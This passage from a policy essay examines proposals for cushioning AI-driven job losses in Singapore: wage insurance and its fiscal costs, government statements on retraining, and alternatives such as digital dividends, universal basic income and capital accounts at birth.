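A national scheme could also lower the wages employers offer. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans filing new unemployment claims were eligible for wage insurance, and employers didn't know who they were. If every displaced professional in Singapore had wage insurance, a firm could cut its offer to the analyst by S$200 a month and the analyst would lose only S$100. Some of the public money would end up with employers.

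Khanna is least convincing when he suggests that the scheme might pay for itself. The US scheme did, according to Hyman and colleagues, who estimate that the government gained US$10,818 per eligible worker and spent about US$2,970 on payments and US$149 on administration. But slightly over half of the gain came from lower spending on unemployment insurance. In Singapore, professionals who earned more than S$5,000 a month get no Jobseeker Support, so the government saves nothing on benefits when they return to work sooner.

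That leaves tax, which is low in Singapore. Earnings between S$40,000 and S$80,000 a year are taxed at 7%, whereas the American estimate uses 19.3%. If the analyst gained as much as the Americans did, about S$22,800 over four years, the government would collect roughly S$1,600 in extra income tax. The insurance would cost S$27,720 per claimant, or about S$14,700 per eligible worker if only 53% claimed it, the share used in the American cost estimate. Sales tax on workers' extra spending would recover some of the difference, but far from all of it.

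The scheme might still be affordable. Each year's group would cost about S$335 million if retrenchments stay at 4,800 a quarter, nine in ten of the workers affected are professionals, 70% of those professionals find work within a year, and everyone who does loses as much pay as the analyst. This estimate is probably too high for the people it covers, since many would take a smaller pay cut or none. By comparison, the government has committed more than S$1 billion to AI research and development through 2030.

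### The government's position

On May Day 2026 the government promised to protect workers, not jobs. Wage insurance would fit that promise well because it supports workers without preserving their old jobs, but ministers have mostly emphasised training and help changing careers. On National Day, Wong pledged to create better jobs with AI and invest in retraining (Stanciuc, *Singapore’s PM promises AI will lift workers, not leave them behind*, 2026). Later in August, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that support must begin before workers are affected (CNA, *‘Support must begin before workers are affected’*, 2026).

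Early training is useful, especially if, as Lau told Ng, most employers who hire from another sector now want workers to retrain first. But someone has to predict which skills will be needed, and Khanna doubts that a compliance officer can easily become a data scientist. Training also doesn't help workers pay a mortgage based on their old salary.

In August, MPs from the opposition Workers' Party called for more direct support, urging the government to consider minimum retrenchment benefits and unemployment insurance. Minister of State Dinesh Vasu Dash replied that the government's economic blueprint already made similar recommendations (CNA, *WP asks for 'updated growth model' that benefits workers*, 2026). Unemployment insurance would improve the finances of Khanna's wage insurance proposal, because the state would save on unemployment payments whenever wage insurance got professionals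 back to work sooner.

Lau's plans from November come closest to what Khanna wants. They include giving middle-income professionals more support and removing barriers such as age limits. The ministry is also considering restricting employers' access to foreign workers or grants if they can afford retrenchment benefits but refuse to pay them. However, Lau prefers to adapt existing schemes and said that Singaporeans do not need "another list of new schemes and acronyms". No official reply on wage insurance has been found. Raising the S$5,000 ceiling on Jobseeker Support would meet part of Khanna's complaint without a new scheme, but it wouldn't help people once they had taken a lower-paid job.

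Meanwhile, support for adoption keeps growing. *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI* (Subhani, 2026) reports three more initiatives for companies in October. Two weeks earlier, Wong had said that Singapore would adopt AI at a pace that kept the benefits broad-based (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*).

### Dividends, basic income and capital accounts

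Wage insurance helps only people who lose income. To give all citizens a share of what AI earns, Khanna suggests a digital dividend, a payment funded by the profits or taxes that AI generates. He names the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, the entrepreneur and former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist David Autor as advocates. According to Khanna, they argue that the public should get a return because AI builds on decades of collective knowledge and publicly funded research.

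Khanna lists taxes on automation, profit-sharing by companies and levies on platforms that deploy AI at scale as possible sources of money. A tax on automation would work against the 400% deduction, since the government would be subsidising and taxing the same purchases. The larger difficulty is that many of the biggest AI profits go to American companies, which Singapore has limited power to tax. A levy on their services might just raise prices for Singaporean users.

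His model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which he says distributes a share of oil revenues to residents. Alaska actually invests part of its oil revenue through the fund and pays the dividend from the earnings. It could do this because it owned the oil. Singapore doesn't own the leading AI models, though it could buy shares in the companies that do.

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not AI has made any profits that year. Governments would normally fund it from general taxation, and the usual objection is the cost. Paying a million people S$500 a month would cost S$6 billion a year, and S$500 is far too little to live on in Singapore. Spence objected for a different reason. He told Khanna that it "may not be a bad idea" but only puts a floor under incomes, leaving most people at that floor while a few capture the wealth that capital generates.

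Spence expects AI to make the economy more capital-intensive, shifting income from workers to owners of capital. In the US, the richest 10% already hold about two-thirds of net worth and the bottom half about 2.5%. He therefore wants people to own more of the economy. One option is for governments to claim a share of the returns on capital and redistribute it. Singapore already does something similar by drawing on returns from the state's investment funds for its budget.

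The more ambitious option is to give each person a capital account at birth, invested in something like an index fund that tracks the whole market. The government would presumably pay the first deposit, but after that the account would grow with company profits and wouldn't depend on a new tax each year. An index fund would also give people a share in the profits of foreign companies that Singapore can't tax.

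The main objection is that it takes so long. A deposit of S$10,000 growing at 5% a year after inflation would be worth about S$43,000 after 30 years. Withdrawing 4% of that would provide around S$1,700 a year, which is less than one month of a S$2,310 monthly pay cut. A meaningful income would require far larger deposits. A child born in 2026 would reach working age only in the 2040s, and Khanna's 50-year-old software engineer, with a mortgage and dependants, would get nothing.
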